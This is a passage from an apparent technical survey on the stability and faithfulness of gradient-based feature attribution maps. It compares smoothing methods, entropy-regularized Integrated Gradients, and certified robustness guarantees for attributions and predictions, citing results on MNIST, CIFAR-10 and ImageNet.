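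They tested both methods against their own attack, which alters an image so that its map matches that of an unrelated photograph. Lowering $\beta$ or increasing SmoothGrad's noise restored the original map for every attribution method they tried. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but both kinds of smoothed map were substantially harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. Softplus smoothing takes one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies of the image.

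### Sensitivity and infidelity after smoothing

A smoothed map could be more stable and less accurate. Yeh and colleagues argue that the right amount of smoothing improves both properties, and they prove a theorem about each. For stability, let $k(x,z)$ be the weight that the average at $x$ gives to the map at a nearby input $z$. If the same noise is used everywhere, then

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi_k,x,r)\le\int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,z,r)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

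The smoothed map's sensitivity at $x$ is at most the average sensitivity of the original map in the neighbourhood of $x$, but it can still exceed the original map's sensitivity at $x$ itself. For a function that returns the larger of its two inputs, with a radius of 0.01 and $\sigma=0.1$, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ from 1.41 to 0.06. At $(1.00,\,0.90)$, the original max-sensitivity is 0 because the two inputs are not equal anywhere within the radius, and smoothing raises it to 0.05.

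The theorem on faithfulness has the same form. It bounds the smoothed map's infidelity, the squared error when the map predicts the effect of a large change to the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k,x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to the large change varies little across the neighbourhood, relative to the size of the maps' errors. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, and it is small if the maps at neighbouring inputs err in opposite directions. Yeh and colleagues state the condition $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, but the fraction is positive only if $C_1$ is below ¼. Even then, an improvement is certain only if $C_2$ is smaller than the denominator. With $C_1=0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6.

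The two-input function gives an example of such an improvement. When the first feature falls by 0.5, the plain gradient's prediction is wrong by 0.49 at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and exactly right at $(0.99,\,1.00)$. The smoothed map predicts that the output will fall by 0.26 at the first input and 0.24 at the second, but the true falls are 0.01 and 0. Its average squared error is 0.06, half the plain gradient's 0.12, although its prediction at the second input is worse.

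The table shows Yeh and colleagues' measurements with 200 noisy copies per image. Lower values are better. The infidelity values are comparable only within a dataset, because the test used different large changes for each dataset.

| Dataset and map | Max-sensitivity, original | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
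| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

They conclude that smoothing improved both measures in every case. The gains on MNIST are large, but infidelity hardly changed on the photographs, and the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 did not change. The results better support the conclusion that this much smoothing did no harm by this test. More smoothing did harm. When they increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. The most stable map was also not the most faithful. A map built to minimize infidelity on MNIST had a higher sensitivity than the smoothed gradient, 0.35 against 0.23, but its infidelity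 was only 0.51.

### The input or its neighbourhood

A smoothed map is more stable than the gradient partly because it describes the model over a region, rather than the output's response to a tiny change at one input. SmoothGrad gives the best linear summary of the model over that region, whose size the user chooses.

To support the summary, Yeh and colleagues construct a function of $a$ and $b$ whose gradient alternates in narrow stripes between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At $(20,\,11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so $b$ appears not to matter. But raising $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. A map smoothed over a very wide region is close to $(½,\,½)$, which predicts this rise exactly. People also tend to apply an explanation to similar inputs, and the summary is less likely to mislead them when they do.

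The same function also provides the argument against smoothing. If $b$ rises only to 11.95, the output stays at 16, as the gradient predicted, and the smoothed map is wrong. A smoothed map would similarly mislead an applicant who can improve her savings rating only slightly. Smoothing also hides the stripes, which a developer would want to know about.

In the example from Kiourti and colleagues, a network misclassified nearly every noisy copy of an image at a noise level of 0.04. To explain the prediction for such an image, SmoothGrad with its usual noise would average mostly over images that the network labels differently.

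Estimates of how much smoothing reduces faithfulness vary with the test. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity of the methods they compared. Myana and colleagues tested six methods on six ImageNet networks by restoring the highest-scored pixels first, and SmoothGrad came last on every network, whether they measured confidence or accuracy. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with labelled parts, to compare each part's total score with the fall in the logit when that part was removed. SmoothGrad was the best of the six on two of the three networks in this test. Adding up the scores within a part may cancel errors that matter when individual pixels are ranked.

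A smoothed map is more useful than the gradient when the changes a user cares about are about as large as the noise. The gradient is more appropriate for smaller changes, and a method that measures the change directly is more appropriate for larger ones. The noise level is therefore part of the explanation, and a smoothed map is hard to interpret without it.

### Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients

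Myana and colleagues smooth how the credit is divided, without adding noise. At each point on the path, their variant of Integrated Gradients uses the weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$ at that point on the path. They recommend $\tau=3$. At that setting, a pixel with a derivative of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than one with a derivative of zero, while a pixel with a derivative of 3 gets 20 times as much.

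They split the change in the map into two parts. One comes from the change in the output along the path, and the other from the change in the weights. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, its gradient has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, and the path has length $\ell$, then for a small perturbation $\eta$ the two parts are at most about

$$\Big(L_f+\tfrac12L_g\,\ell\Big)\|\eta\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,\ell}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\| .$$

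Raising $\tau$ reduces only the second bound. Myana and colleagues describe the first as the change that a faithful method should reflect. But when the larger of two inputs switches from one feature to the other, the output stays the same, and a faithful gradient changes only in how it divides credit between the features. The method suppresses that change along with the noise. Its map is $(0.58,\,0.42)$ at $(1.00,\,0.99)$ and $(0.42,\,0.58)$ at $(0.99,\,1.00)$, which makes it about six times as stable as Integrated Gradients in this example.

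The map still jumps at the tie, so no finite bound can hold for this function. For networks with rectified linear units, Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to a smoothed copy of the network, which can be made arbitrarily close to the original. But as the copy gets closer, its $L_g$ grows without limit, and so does the bound.

Much of the maps' measured gain in stability comes from the small scale of their scores. The weights add up to 1, so a nearly flat map over 150,528 values has very small scores, and the distance between two such maps is also small. On max-sensitivity, which the study did not adjust for scale, the method was 31 to 200 times better than the next-best one, depending on the network. On relative input stability, which does adjust for scale, it was 1.4 to 13 times better.

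Myana and colleagues also searched for damaging perturbations, a stricter test than random noise. They changed each value by at most 0.1, took 100 gradient steps from each of three random starting points, and kept the predicted class the same. They ran this attack on three methods that allow it: their own, Integrated Gradients, and a variant that uses squared gradients as weights.

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Squared-gradient weights | Entropy-regularized, under attack | Entropy-regularized, random noise |
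|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 117.3 | 65.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet | 65.0 | 77.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | 40.6 | 39.7 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| ViT-Base | 52.3 | 58.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| EVA-02 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| DeiT3 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

These scores are adjusted for scale, and the first three numeric columns show medians under attack. The entropy-regularized maps were the most stable on every network, by a factor of 3.6 to 63. On ResNet101 and ViT-Base, however, the attack appears to have done less damage than random noise. It therefore probably did not find the worst case on those two networks, although the two tests may summarize the images differently.

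The entropy-regularized map loses faithfulness most clearly in its signs, because squaring the derivatives gives every feature credit of the same sign at each step. For the score $2x_1-x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $(2,\,-1)$, exactly what each feature adds. With $\tau=3$, the entropy-regularized map gives $(0.73,\,0.27)$, which credits the second feature with raising a score that it lowers. The ranking tests on photographs showed little loss of faithfulness overall.

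Myana and colleagues also tested the method with the sign of each derivative restored. The maps then overlapped better with the objects in the images but did worse on every ranking test. Max-sensitivity rose by a factor of 2 to 7 on two networks and by one to two orders of magnitude on the other four. Part of the method's stability therefore comes from ignoring whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

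### Certifying the highest-scored pixels

None of these experiments rules out a perturbation that the search missed. A certificate does so by proving, for one particular input, that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the result by more than a stated amount. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify top-k overlap for smoothed gradient maps.

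They first scale every map so that its scores lie between 0 and 1, and then average over Gaussian noise. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can change only so fast as the input moves, however steep the model is, so the model's largest gradient drops out of the bound. Let $s_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th highest smoothed score and $F$ the cumulative normal distribution. If

$$F\!\left(F^{-1}\big(s_{(i)}\big)-\frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)\ge s_{(2k-i)},$$

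then at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels stay in the top $k$ under every perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most $\rho$. For $k=100$ and $i=80$, the condition guarantees that the top 80 pixels stay above every pixel ranked 120th or lower. Only the 19 pixels ranked 101st to 119th could then enter the top 100 ahead of any of the top 80, so at least 80 of the original 100 remain.

Ordinary SmoothGrad does not give useful certificates. With 50 noisy copies of a photograph, the allowance for sampling error is 0.395 in each direction, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the allowance falls to 0.031, but the certificates were still unsatisfactory. Levine and colleagues therefore changed the map so that, in each noisy copy, the highest-scored pixels (the top 10%, for example) get a 1 and the rest get a 0. A pixel's smoothed score is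 then the share of copies in which it got a 1, which leaves larger gaps between pixels. If $\rho/\sigma$ is 0.3, a pixel with a smoothed score of 0.90 is certain to stay above any pixel that scores 0.75 or less, apart from sampling error.

This gave meaningful certificates on ImageNet, but only for very small perturbations. Levine and colleagues used $\rho=0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and counted the top 20% of the map. That distance is enough to change 58 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness step each. An attack that changes every value by eight steps moves the image about 400 times as far.

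Their map was also more stable than SmoothGrad's under actual attacks on CIFAR-10, but no more stable than one made by averaging the squares of the gradients, a simple variant of SmoothGrad that has no useful certificate. In a separate test on MNIST, standard adversarial training barely protected the map against an attack aimed at it, with an overlap of 58.5%, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network.

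The theorem holds for any procedure that returns scores between 0 and 1, so a fixed heatmap that does not depend on the input can get both a perfect stability score and a perfect certificate.

### Certifying the prediction instead of the map

In a more recent group of guarantees, "stable" has a different meaning. The tester keeps a set of selected features, such as the top $k$ in a map, and hides the rest of the input. The explanation is stable if revealing a few more features does not change the model's prediction. The tester never perturbs the original input or computes a second map.

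Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, define two versions. Let $\alpha$ be the selected set, and let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ contain every set that adds at most $r$ features to it. The explanation is hard-stable with radius $r$ if the model predicts the same class for every set in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$. Soft stability measures the share of these sets that keep the class:

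$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'\sim\Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\text{the class for }\alpha'\text{ is the same as for }\alpha\big].$$

In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognizes a loggerhead turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME selected. When three more parts are visible, it predicts a coral reef.

Checking every set is impractical for most models. Multiplicative Smoothing, which Xue and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by changing the model. The smoothed classifier hides features at random, keeping each with probability $\lambda$, and averages the predictions. A newly revealed feature can affect the result only when the random mask keeps it, so it changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. If the leading class is ahead by $\Delta$, adding $r$ features cannot change the prediction as long as

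$$2r\lambda<\Delta .$$

The lead is at most 1, so this argument always certifies fewer than $1/(2\lambda)$ features. If the classifier keeps half the features, the argument certifies none. If it keeps one in eight, the argument certifies at most three, and a classifier that sees an eighth of its input is likely to be less accurate. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

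Jin and colleagues do not modify the model and estimate $\tau_r$ from randomly drawn sets. They need 738 draws to get within 0.05 of the true share with 95% confidence, regardless of the model or the number of features. They report stronger guarantees than with Multiplicative Smoothing. They also found that mild smoothing of this kind raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

Their procedure also gives a certificate for hard stability. If 59 random sets all keep the class, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of the sets change it. This guarantee is weaker than hard stability, which allows no exceptions. With 100 hidden features and a radius of 3 there are 166,751 sets, so more than 8,300 could still change the class. Someone who chooses which features to reveal could pick one of those sets.

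Useless explanations can also score well on stability. An explanation that selects every feature is hard-stable at any radius because there are no features left to add. One that selects no features may score well too, since revealing a few patches may not change the network's prediction for a blank image. The definition compares predictions only with the prediction for the selected features, so a tester also has to check that those features give the same class as the full input.

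An explanation can be perfectly stable in this sense even where the map is as unstable as possible. Suppose a lender approves an application when the larger of two ratings, income and savings, is above 0.5. At $(1.00,\,0.99)$ the gradient map selects income, and the model approves the application from income alone. Revealing the savings rating does not change the decision, so the explanation is hard-stable. At $(0.99,\,1.00)$ the map selects savings, and that explanation is also hard-stable.

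### What each guarantee covers

The table includes a guarantee for the unsmoothed gradient map. Levine and colleagues report that Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculate how far an input to a network with rectified linear units can move before it leaves the surrounding region where the network is linear. The gradient map stays exactly the same up to that distance.

| Guarantee | What it smooths | What it certifies |
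|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad bound | The map | A limit on how fast the exact average changes, which depends on the model's steepest gradient |
| Softplus bound | The copy of the network that produces the map | A limit on how fast that copy's gradient changes direction |
| Levine and colleagues | The map, after scaling it to between 0 and 1 | The number of top-k pixels that stay in the top k within a given distance |
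| Lee and colleagues | Nothing | The distance within which the gradient map does not change |
| Multiplicative Smoothing | The model | That the smoothed classifier keeps its class when anyone adds up to $r$ features |
| Soft stability | Nothing; it samples the model as it is | The share of added sets that keep the class, within a sampling error |

For a model that outputs the larger of its two inputs, the method of Lee and colleagues would certify a distance of 0.007 at $(1.00,\,0.99)$, which is the distance to the nearest point where the inputs tie. No method could certify more for the exact gradient map, because the correct map changes at the tie. Guaranteeing stability over a larger distance requires a different model or a map of something other than the gradient.
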